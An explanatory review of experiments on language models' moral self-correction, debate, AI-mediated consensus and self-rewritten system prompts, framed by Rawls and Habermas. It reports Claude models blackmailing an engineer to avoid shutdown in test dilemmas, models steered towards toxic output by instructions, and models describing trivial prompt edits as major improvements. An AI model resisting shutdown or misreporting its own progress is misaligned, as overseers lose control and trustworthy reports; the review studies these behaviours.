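# Language-model experiments on moral deliberation, self-critique and AI-mediated consensus

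## What the experiments test, and the terms needed to read them

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers have tried language models on moral questions in several ways. In self-correction, a model is told to review its own answer and revises it without outside information. In multi-agent debate, several copies of one or more models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In mediation, a model reads people's opinions on a disputed matter and drafts a group statement, which is meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024.

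The old philosophical question of whether different people would end up with the same values if they reflected carefully enough underlies this work. If they would, the values that a good process of reflection settles on are evidence of what those shared values are. If careful reflection can lead to different values, the result depends partly on the starting point and on how the process ran, and agreement needs some further explanation. Two terms recur throughout, and neither implies that the outcome is correct. Convergence means that one party's answers or opinions stop changing, or that those of several parties move closer together. Consensus means that all members of a group give the same verdict or endorse the same statement.

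### Reflection alone and reflection together

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of careful reflection by one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she starts from considered judgments, which are moral verdicts she reaches while well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for those verdicts. When the two conflict, she may change either. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes an example from Rawls in which the principle that whatever the majority wants is just seems plausible, but conflicts with the judgment that everyone has an inviolable right to freedom of conscience. In this case she keeps the judgment and changes the principle. She reaches reflective equilibrium once she has adjusted her principles and judgments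 until they fit together. In the narrow form, she only makes the views she began with consistent. In the wide form, which Rawls thought was the one that matters for moral philosophy, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and her whole outlook may change.

Rawls left open whether reflective equilibrium would lead everyone to the same moral view. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail, 2011) collects the relevant passages. The equilibrium is "not necessarily stable", since a new case can upset it, and a search carried to its limit might lead to one moral conception or a "plurality of conceptions". Critics add that two conscientious people may reach conflicting equilibria, that one person may reach different ones at different times, and that the order or framing of the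 cases may affect the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises checking whether the two people started from different judgments, adjusted them differently, or considered different principles. If both routes still look sound, Scanlon accepts that the two views are equally justified. Richard Brandt worried, more fundamentally, that a person's confidence in her starting judgments does not make them credible, so her final beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be fiction.

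In *Communicative Ethics*, the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1998) holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in an exchange of reasons. The exchange must exclude nobody who could make a relevant contribution, and it must give all participants an equal opportunity to contribute. Participants must mean what they say and be free of external and internal coercion, so that only the "unforced force of the better argument" decides whether they accept the norm. Habermas distinguishes this kind of agreement from a contract, which each party accepts because it serves that party's own interests. The two could have identical wording and differ only in why people accepted them.

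The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes a dispute over whether the discussion has to be real. Immanuel Kant thought a person could test a moral rule alone, by asking whether he could will it as a law for everyone. Habermas wanted actual dialogue instead. But nobody can assemble everyone a norm affects, since some may not be born yet, so the participants have to imagine the point of view of those who are absent and speak for them. Critics reply that a real conversation that relies so much on imagination hardly differs from one person thinking. Their objection is stronger when a single model speaks for all the parties.

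### What the experiments borrow from these ideas

Philosophers had already used computers to study whether several individuals' equilibria converge, simulating toy reasoners with formal logic or simple classifiers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* and conclude that it doesn't carry over to machine learning because its belief spaces are too simple and it lacks learning. Unlike the toy reasoners, language models can at least read and write ordinary moral arguments.

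Self-correction partly resembles Rawls's back-and-forth. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers using a written list of principles. Brophy points out that the list stays fixed. The model has some room to reinterpret the principles, much as a court reinterprets a constitution, but it cannot amend them when they conflict with a firm judgment about a case. When a researcher simply tells a model to review its answer, the model has no stated principles to work from, and the point at which its answers stop changing is only loosely an "equilibrium".

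Multi-agent debate easily meets some of the conditions for fair discussion, since every copy of the model can have the same number of turns and can question anything. It is harder to say what sincerity means for a copy, especially when the researcher has assigned the position it must defend. Copies of one model also lack the separate lives and interests that Habermas wanted participants to bring to the discussion.

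Mediation still involves real people, each of whom can accept or reject the draft. But it may lose the exchange of reasons between them, because a model stands between them and writes the draft. A statement that everyone endorses could be an agreement in the demanding sense, something closer to a contract, or just well worded. It could also be what Rawls in his later work called an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks accept the same principles for different reasons.

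### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, along with the values and biases in the text, as Brophy notes. Fine-tuning then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example replies that show the behaviour they want, and then on human preferences. Raters rank several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that the second model predicts would rank highly. The finished model already leans towards some answers before anyone gives it a moral dilemma. An inherited bias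 is a leaning in the outcome that comes from this training and not from the reasons or views the model is given.

The model's weights normally stay fixed in these experiments. When a copy of the model switches sides in a debate, the same weights are producing a different continuation from a longer text. That text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The system prompt may include a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired nurse with strong religious convictions. Researchers use persona prompts to create variety among copies.

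To pick each word, the model gives every possible next word a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring words. The probability of word i is proportional to e^(z_i/T), where z_i is its score. Suppose the whole verdict is one word, yes or no, and yes scores two points higher. The model then answers yes 88 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. If p is the chance of a yes, five copies that answer separately will all match with probability p^5 + (1 − p)^5, which is 53 per cent at T = 1 and 91 per cent at T = 0.5. Models often write out their reasoning before the verdict, so many random draws feed into it, but a group can still show homogeneity, meaning little variety among its answers, before any discussion begins.

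### Four explanations of agreement

Suppose a researcher gives five copies of one model an invented case. A woman promised her dying brother that she would look after his racing pigeons for as long as they lived. Two years later the birds take up every weekend and she hardly sees her daughter. May she give them to a breeder? In the system prompt, the researcher tells the copies to discuss the case and reach a joint recommendation. They answer in turn, each reading the earlier answers first, and after two rounds all five conclude that she may give the birds away.

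A reader cannot tell from the transcript alone why the models agree. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* addresses the same problem among scientists. When nobody can independently check an agreed view, the agreement supports the view only if shared knowledge explains the agreement better than rival explanations do. These rivals are luck, circumstances that mislead everybody (a common bias, for example), and motives for agreeing that have nothing to do with truth. For language models, the list needs adapting to distinguish four explanations: shared good reasons, shared training, conformity and an instruction to agree.

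The copies may agree because the reasons for the verdict are good and each copy's answer followed from them. If so, the verdict should stay the same when the model or the speaking order changes, since neither has any bearing on the case. Some verdicts should change when relevant facts do, for example if the breeder means to kill the birds or the daughter left home years ago. No single control can establish this explanation, which gains support mainly as the other explanations are ruled out. It helps to have a human baseline, which is the verdicts of people who judge the same case under the same rules. If people split evenly over the pigeons, the reasons are probably less compelling than five matching answers make them seem.

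Shared training is harder to rule out. The five copies have identical weights, so asking all of them is more like asking one person five times than asking five people. Miller uses the term "epistemic misfortune" for cases in which something systematically misleads people who seem justified in their views and who have little or no chance of correcting the error on their own. More discussion among the same parties is then a poor remedy. Miller asks for social diversity among those who agree, and the nearest equivalent here is to run the case on different models, preferably from different developers. If another developer's copies all conclude that she must keep the birds, the first result probably had much to do with training. If they also conclude that she may give the birds away, training remains a possible explanation, because developers may have trained on much of the same text, and the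 human baseline is again the better comparison. Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to take this explanation seriously. In their account, debate amounts to a search for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the model, guided by a signal already present after pretraining.

Conformity is the tendency to adopt a verdict because others have given it. For example, the first copy may happen to say yes and the rest follow it. To test for this, the researcher runs no-discussion repeats, putting the case to single copies many times and comparing the spread of their verdicts with the spread after discussion. The repeats also show how often five answers would match by chance. If single copies say yes 88 per cent of the time, unanimity is unremarkable. If they say yes half the time, five independent answers would be unanimous only once in sixteen tries, so a group that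 nearly always ends unanimous does so because of the discussion.

The discussion may still have worked by persuasion, and varying the speaking order helps to check this. Reordering identical copies changes nothing, so the researcher has to give them different personas or fix the opening verdict. If the group ends at "she may" whenever a yes comes first and at "she may not" whenever a no comes first, the order probably determined the outcome. Inertia, the opposite tendency, makes the results harder to interpret because a copy that repeats its own earlier verdict can appear to disagree on principle. McMahon, a critic of Habermas whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, described the extreme case of deference. If every participant withheld judgment until all the others had voted, nobody would have any reason to judge from their own point of view.

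Another explanation, and the simplest, is that the system prompt asked for a joint recommendation and the copies produced one. Miller describes a human parallel, a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it hid their disagreement about safe levels of exposure, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. People are likely to form this type of consensus whether or not the agreed view is true. Researchers can easily test for it in models by changing only the instructions, either to ask for five separate verdicts or to say that a divided result is acceptable. If the copies then disagree, the original instruction was producing the consensus. If they still agree, a weaker version of the explanation remains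 possible, because raters who preferred agreeable answers during fine-tuning may have given the model a tendency to agree that no system prompt fully removes.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so one control is seldom enough. The five copies might share a leaning from training, strengthen it by conforming to one another, and state it unanimously because the prompt asked for unanimity. There might still be good reasons to let the pigeons go.

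## One model correcting its own answers over several rounds

When a single model reviews its own answer, it has nobody else's verdict to follow, so if its answers settle, conformity can't explain it. The remaining explanations are good reasons, training and the researcher's instruction. A model can also look settled when it is only repeating itself. The experiments on this question grew out of a training method with a more practical purpose.

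### The critique-and-revision loop

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it often went along with bad requests. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then add a pre-written request for the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its last response. The model writes a critique, saying that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers add a second pre-written request, to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the hacking. The new response replaces the old one, and the critique and revision can be repeated.

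Each pair of requests forms one principle of the "constitution". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts that people or models had written to provoke harmful replies. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with helpful answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against a principle, and its choices replaced human preferences about harm in further training.

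The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions sometimes helped further, though the improvement was harder to see by reading them. A separate scoring model rated the replies as more harmless and less helpful with each revision, but Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. The improvement therefore can't depend entirely on the reasons given in the critiques.

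### Correction by instruction alone

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) told models to avoid bias, without repeated rounds of correction. One of their questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The researchers asked such questions plainly, then with a request for an unbiased answer, and then with a further prompt to think about how to avoid bias before answering. In their largest model, the last version cut the bias score by 84 per cent compared with the plain question.

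The model receives the instruction before it has an answer to review, so this isn't strictly self-correction, but later researchers adopted both the name and the prompts. Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability appeared at 22 billion parameters, while *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that a model needs to be that large.

Two other results from Ganguli and colleagues show that a corrected answer depends on both the instruction and the model's earlier training. In one test, models chose a pronoun for a person in a named occupation, such as a nurse. Without any instruction, the largest models' choices partly followed the real share of women in each job. When the researchers told the models to avoid gender bias, the correlation fell to about zero, and when they told them to match the employment statistics, it rose close to one. The researchers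 say it isn't clear which of these is right. In the other test, a model decided whether to admit a student to a law class. With the plain question, Black students had a 3 per cent disadvantage. When the model was told to ignore race and reasoned before answering, they had a 7 per cent advantage. With the instruction alone, the model treated Black and white students equally after about 600 steps of training on human feedback, but with more steps it began to discriminate against white students.

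### How far such training carries over

Anthropic has continued to use self-revision to produce training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to escape a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

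A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked even better, although it looked less like the test. Claude drafted each reply, reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, by then a longer statement from Anthropic of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the reply to fit. With the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 1 per cent. Without it, the rate was 19 per cent, not far below the starting rate. A single round of self-revision therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but only after the model was trained further on the revised replies, and with a standard that people at Anthropic had supplied.

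Training on the advice conversations also improved behaviour on a broader audit, which training on near-copies of the test did not. Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out situations that their tests miss, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. But Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A written self-critique from such a model could leave out much of what produced the revision.

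### Repeating the request

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-correction settles down when a model is asked for it repeatedly. They used six tasks, three of which concern bias or harm. In the bias task, the model answered ambiguous questions like those Ganguli and colleagues used. In the jailbreak defence task, it judged whether its own previous response described harmful behaviour; jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In the detoxification task, it completed sentence openings that tend to attract offensive endings. The other three tasks were writing a sentence from a long list of concepts, answering questions about pictures and locating objects in pictures. GPT-4 did the picture tasks. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, did the rest, so all the moral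 results come from one small model.

In the first round, Liu and colleagues gave the model the question with an instruction to produce an unbiased answer or a non-toxic completion. From the second round on, the model saw the whole conversation so far, followed by a standard request. For bias, they asked it to keep its previous answer if it was very confident that the answer was unbiased, and otherwise to update it. For detoxification, they asked it to evaluate the toxicity of its last completion and write a less toxic one. They ran ten rounds for detoxification and the sentence-writing task and five for the others. Liu and colleagues wrote every instruction and fixed the number of rounds, whereas in some other experiments models rewrite their own system prompts and choose when to stop.

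On the bias and jailbreak questions, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. Detoxification leveled off within about six rounds on average.

These results show less reflection than the word "self-correction" suggests. In the bias test, the first instruction came with the question, so the first round repeated the one-off instruction of Ganguli and colleagues rather than revising an earlier answer. The four reviews that followed made no difference to performance, possibly because telling a model to keep an answer it feels confident about discourages changes. In detoxification, each request asked for a new completion, so the toxicity score levelled off but the text may not have. Because that score can't go below zero, it has to level off eventually if every request lowers it.

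### The proposed mechanism

Liu and colleagues explain the levelling off with a chain of causes. The instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write. Its wording then varies less, and performance stabilises. They treat the concept as either moral or immoral, so the probability of an output y, given the whole conversation x, is

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) · p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) · p(immoral | x).

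Suppose the model writes something harmless 95 per cent of the time when the moral concept is active and 20 per cent of the time when the immoral concept is active. If an instruction raises the probability of the moral concept from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a harmless reply rises from 57.5 to 87.5 per cent. Further rounds can add at most another 7.5 points. The formula explains why improvement would level off, but it works equally well with the two concepts swapped.

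Liu and colleagues used a probe to measure the concept. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its internal state. They trained a simple classifier to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy, and used its weights as a direction that stands for toxicity. For each round, they calculated how closely the model's internal state pointed in that direction, averaged over the layers. For bias, they built the comparison from statements that spelled out the stereotype. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the answer options in multiple-choice tasks, and from how much the meaning varied among sampled completions in writing tasks.

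The toxicity reading levelled off after several rounds, and uncertainty fell too, but the evidence that one drives the other is weaker. Liu and colleagues picked pairs of rounds at random and trained another classifier to predict, from the change in the concept reading alone, whether uncertainty had gone up or down. It was right 83 per cent of the time. But if both measures drift steadily over the rounds, the classifier only needs to detect which of the two rounds came later. Performance also stopped improving before uncertainty reached its lowest point. Liu and colleagues infer that a moderate fall in uncertainty is enough. They may be right, but a loose connection between uncertainty and performance would produce much the same pattern.

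### The same loop with immoral instructions

In their most informative test, Liu and colleagues reversed the instructions, telling the model to complete the sentence with toxic and harmful content and, in every later round, to write something much more toxic than the last version. The probe reading settled again, but at a more toxic level than with no correction instruction. In another run, they gave moral instructions in most rounds but immoral ones in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each immoral instruction immediately pushed the reading sharply towards toxicity, even when all the preceding instructions had been moral.

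Convergence in this set-up therefore can't show that the model has found a morally better answer, because the model also converges on a worse one when asked to. The earlier rounds don't build up anything like a considered position either. A person who had reached reflective equilibrium about cruelty would have reasons, from her earlier reflection, to refuse a request for something crueller. A more heavily trained assistant might also refuse, but probably in the first round, before any self-correction.

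Liu and colleagues call this property "irreversibility", but one instruction reverses the state. They seem to mean that the concept stays moral for as long as the instructions do. Their data support that narrower claim, but "instruction-dependence" would be a better name because the stability depends on the instructions. The measurement also has a problem, because the probe read the model's state on the input text, which included the instruction. Some of each jump may therefore reflect the request and not what the model went on to write.

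Lee, Chang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) by scoring the replies and reading internal states only over the words of the reply. They tested six open models with up to about seven billion parameters. The models gave their first reply without any moral instruction, so the first round of correction was a real revision. In one of the four tasks, the models completed toxic sentence openings and made the result less toxic; in another, they completed harmless openings and made the result more toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most toxic.

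| Model | Less toxic: first reply | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | More toxic: first reply | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
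| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Between 83 and 94 per cent of the fall in toxicity over four rounds came in the first round, which matches what Bai and colleagues had noticed by reading revisions. Every model's toxicity moved in the instructed direction, but the models ended at different levels. After four requests for less toxic text, LFM2's output was still more toxic than that of Mistral or either Zephyr model had been at the start.

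In the other two tasks, the models described what a person would do in an everyday situation, then revised the action once so that it either respected or broke a social norm. A classifier estimated how likely each action was to respect the norm. The estimates were between 0.85 and 0.92 before the revision. They rose to about 0.99 when the models were told to respect the norm and fell below 0.09 when they were told to break it.

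The models seem to have inherited a bias towards inoffensive language that shows only under weaker instructions. When the researchers asked for respectful, non-toxic text but left out the explicit ban on hate speech and profanity, most models cleaned up their replies nearly as well. When they asked for toxic text but left out the explicit demand for hate speech or profanity, toxicity after one round reached only 0.09 to 0.23. Lee and colleagues similarly say that a weaker instruction has no impact on the norm-breaking task, but in their own figures even that instruction brought the estimates down to 0.15 or less.

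Earlier training can also affect which values later training produces. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how the models were supposed to behave, then gave them the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on what the documents described. A position that seems to result from self-correction may therefore have been likely well before the first critique.

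### Steering and shortcuts

Lee and colleagues' main claim is that the instruction takes effect by shifting the model's internal state in a direction similar to that of a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's average states on two contrasting sets of texts, such as non-toxic and toxic ones. They measured the shift by subtracting the model's average state over the first reply from its average state over the revision. A request to make the reply more concise produced a weaker match, and random directions showed almost none. The similarity held when the steering vector came from a different collection of texts.

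They then added the shift directly to the internal state of a model that had received no correction prompt. On all six models, this could reduce toxicity more than the strong written instruction did. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the correlation between concept and uncertainty. It also leaves less for deliberation to explain, because the shift was an average over 200 other prompts and so can't have contained reasons specific to the sentence in question.

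Models may also get stereotype questions right without recognising the stereotype. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) took cases in which a model had successfully corrected itself and asked it whether the biased version stereotyped a particular group. The model answered this yes-or-no question correctly only 63 to 67 per cent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned small Llama models on short texts that combined a situation, a statement that it involved a stereotype, and an action such as treating men and women equally. Leaving out the statement gave the best self-correction in nine of ten comparisons. Replacing it with a fuller explanation of the stereotype mostly gave worse performance than no fine-tuning.

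The test encourages this shortcut, since the correct answer to every ambiguous question is that nobody can tell. A model could do well just by picking that option whenever the prompt mentions stereotypes. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) goes further, concluding that models lack moral sensitivity and use even outside feedback poorly. The shortcut experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and larger models may be better at explaining what was wrong with an answer.

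### When the right answer is in dispute

Tests of toxicity and stereotyping have agreed answers, so researchers can tell the model what to aim for and count any movement towards it as improvement. They can't do this for contested moral questions, which have no agreed answer. For example, telling a model to be less biased doesn't settle whether a woman who promised to look after her brother's pigeons may give them away.

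Models' verdicts on disputed cases also vary without a request for review. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Given the same text again, the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases. Retelling the story from a different point of view, with the conflict unchanged, flipped 24 per cent of verdicts. In a smaller sample, they varied the request, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system prompt. Verdicts under these structured formats agreed only 68 per cent of the time. A request for review also changes the format, so a revised verdict doesn't by itself mean that the model found a fault in its reasoning. To test whether it did, researchers need a comparison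 that changes the format in the same way without asking for moral reflection.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes an experiment close to self-correction over several rounds. It used two models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3, that sometimes act against their own moral judgment when a scenario puts them under pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did. OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the length limit. In a check with four times the limit, its decision stayed the same in twelve of sixteen scenarios, and the other four didn't all change in the same direction. This kind of deliberation resembles narrow reflective equilibrium, and the models' moral judgment may itself still come from training.

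De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used self-critique to retrain a model. They collected 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then judged the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred, without anyone telling it which duty should take priority.

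The retrained model was more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas from another collection, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent before retraining. Putting four examples in the original model's prompt reduced this further, to 2.1 per cent, without any training, so this sort of consistency is easy to get. The retrained model also hedged much less when giving advice, and its arguments contained many more words like "must" and "should". But its judgment didn't improve correspondingly. When the researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent before. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. It also became less consistent when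 judging other people's arguments, leaving 47 per cent of pairs undecided, up from 34 per cent, mostly because its preference changed with the order.

None of these three studies puts a contested verdict through repeated rounds of plain review, as Liu and colleagues did with toxic sentences. A fair version would use a neutral request that doesn't hint at the right answer, and would start some runs from each of the opposing verdicts. If every run kept its starting verdict, that would suggest inertia. If runs starting from "she may give the pigeons away" and "she may not" reached the same verdict, something in the model or the case would be making them converge. Repeating the test on models with different training would help to distinguish the model's influence from the case's.

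## Models that rewrite their own instructions and choose when to stop

In the experiments on repeated self-correction, researchers wrote the instructions and set the number of rounds. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) left both to the models. Each model started with an empty system prompt, rewrote it as many times as it chose, up to a limit, and declared when it had finished. The prompt describes what the model should care about and how it should behave, so rewriting it is closer to reflecting on a whole outlook than correcting a single answer is. Only the prompt changes, whereas the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) edits its own weights to get better at problems whose solutions can be checked.

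### The loop

In each round, the model reads its current system prompt and a handover note from the previous round. It drafts a new prompt and tests it by playing the user in a chat with a copy of itself that runs on the draft. After writing an evaluation, it commits the draft as the next version, drops it, or declares convergence and ends the run. Stroganov normally capped runs at 20 versions.

The models worked in three modes. In freedom mode, they had no goal and could do nothing if they preferred. In happiness mode, their task was to create a happier version of themselves, and in improvement mode, a better one. Each model decided what "happier" or "better" meant. The instructions presented stopping as acceptable in every mode. Six models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, went through each mode three times, for a total of 54 runs.

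### Which models stopped

| Model | Stopped: freedom | Stopped: happiness | Stopped: improvement | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
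| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the cap, and it still hadn't stopped after 101 versions.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends on the model rather than on the goal. Across all six models, 83 per cent of runs stopped in freedom mode, 50 per cent in happiness mode and 39 per cent in improvement mode. But the two Claude models always stop, and among the other four the rate falls from 75 per cent in freedom mode to 25 per cent in happiness mode and 8 per cent in improvement mode. The goal therefore made a large difference for most of the models, and the trait that distinguishes them may be how they respond to a goal. Some capped runs might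 also have stopped if they had continued. Grok-4's improvement runs hit a technical limit at version 18 or 19, and one of its happiness runs declared convergence only at version 20.

Stroganov also links stopping to how readily a model rejects its own drafts. In several runs, Opus produced text questioning whether it was improving the prompt or just "rearranging deck chairs". The link is loose, since Gemini rejected 44 per cent of its drafts but seldom stopped. It may also be partly due to how the rejection rate is calculated, because a run that stops after two versions has few committed drafts, so any drafts rejected before stopping raise the rate more.

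### What changed between versions

A revision in the long GPT-4o run could change very little. Versions 49 and 50, for example, have the same eight sections. "Enhanced" became "Unbounded", "Adaptive" became "Dynamic" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". In its note on the change, GPT-4o called this a "remarkable evolution" that advanced empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30 per cent of the distinct words in a typical new version were not in the previous one.

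The wording in this run never settled, but the outline seems to have settled long before version 101, so whether the run converged depends on the measure. By contrast, Grok-4's wording had almost stopped changing, but it still didn't declare convergence. In one revision it only added "health literacy" to a list, and in its note it described the result as "a genuine step forward".

Other models changed more. In one happiness run, Gemini took on the persona of a Weaver who joins threads, then replaced it with a Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Four versions later, it returned to the Weaver. GPT-5.1 kept giving itself new permissions, such as being allowed to feel glad that it exists, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. In one run, Sonnet instead cut its prompt from 371 words in the second version to eight in the sixth: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure.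 Thinking together."

### A blind audit of the changes

To test whether such changes affected the models' answers, Stroganov reused questions from the models' own tests in improvement mode. The model answered each question afresh, once under the earlier prompt and once under the later one. The same model, running on the earlier prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times. Stroganov made 76 comparisons covering 58 changes, using two questions for some changes. The audit left out Gemini, which was no longer available.

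| Model | Comparisons | Later prompt better | Earlier prompt better | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Overall, the later prompt won 18 comparisons and lost 16, although the models had committed every change as an improvement. The Claude models' lead comes mostly from their first version, which was compared with an empty prompt. Excluding first versions for all five models leaves 60 comparisons, of which the later prompt won 9 and lost 11. Only six of those 60 involve Claude models, and the later prompt won two, lost two and was undecided in two. The audit therefore provides little evidence that rewriting a prompt after the first version improved the answers, and it can't show whether the Claude models stopped at the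 right moment.

Stroganov reads GPT-4o's 20 undecided comparisons as a sign that its answers didn't change, but they may have more to do with how GPT-4o judges. If it had been guessing, it would have picked the same answer after the swap about half the time. It never did, so it was almost certainly choosing by position, and a better judge might have found differences. A second judge, the same model without a system prompt, gave similar results but has the same weakness.

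The models didn't allow for chance either. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes from improvement mode and found no mention that an apparent improvement might be a fluke of a single test conversation.

### The values in the prompts

Stroganov had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the first and last prompts of every run into short statements and name the value in each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness narrowly missed this cut-off, appearing in four of GPT-4o's runs. The list therefore depends on the cut-off, and also on how the values are grouped, since GPT-4o rarely uses the word "honest" and Stroganov counts its mentions of accuracy and transparency as honesty. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the prompts of the Claude models and GPT-5.1 but appeared in only one run for each of the other three models.

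The shared values were already in the first version, so the models didn't arrive at them by revising. Revision sometimes removed values. In 22 of the 54 runs, vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from one version to the next.

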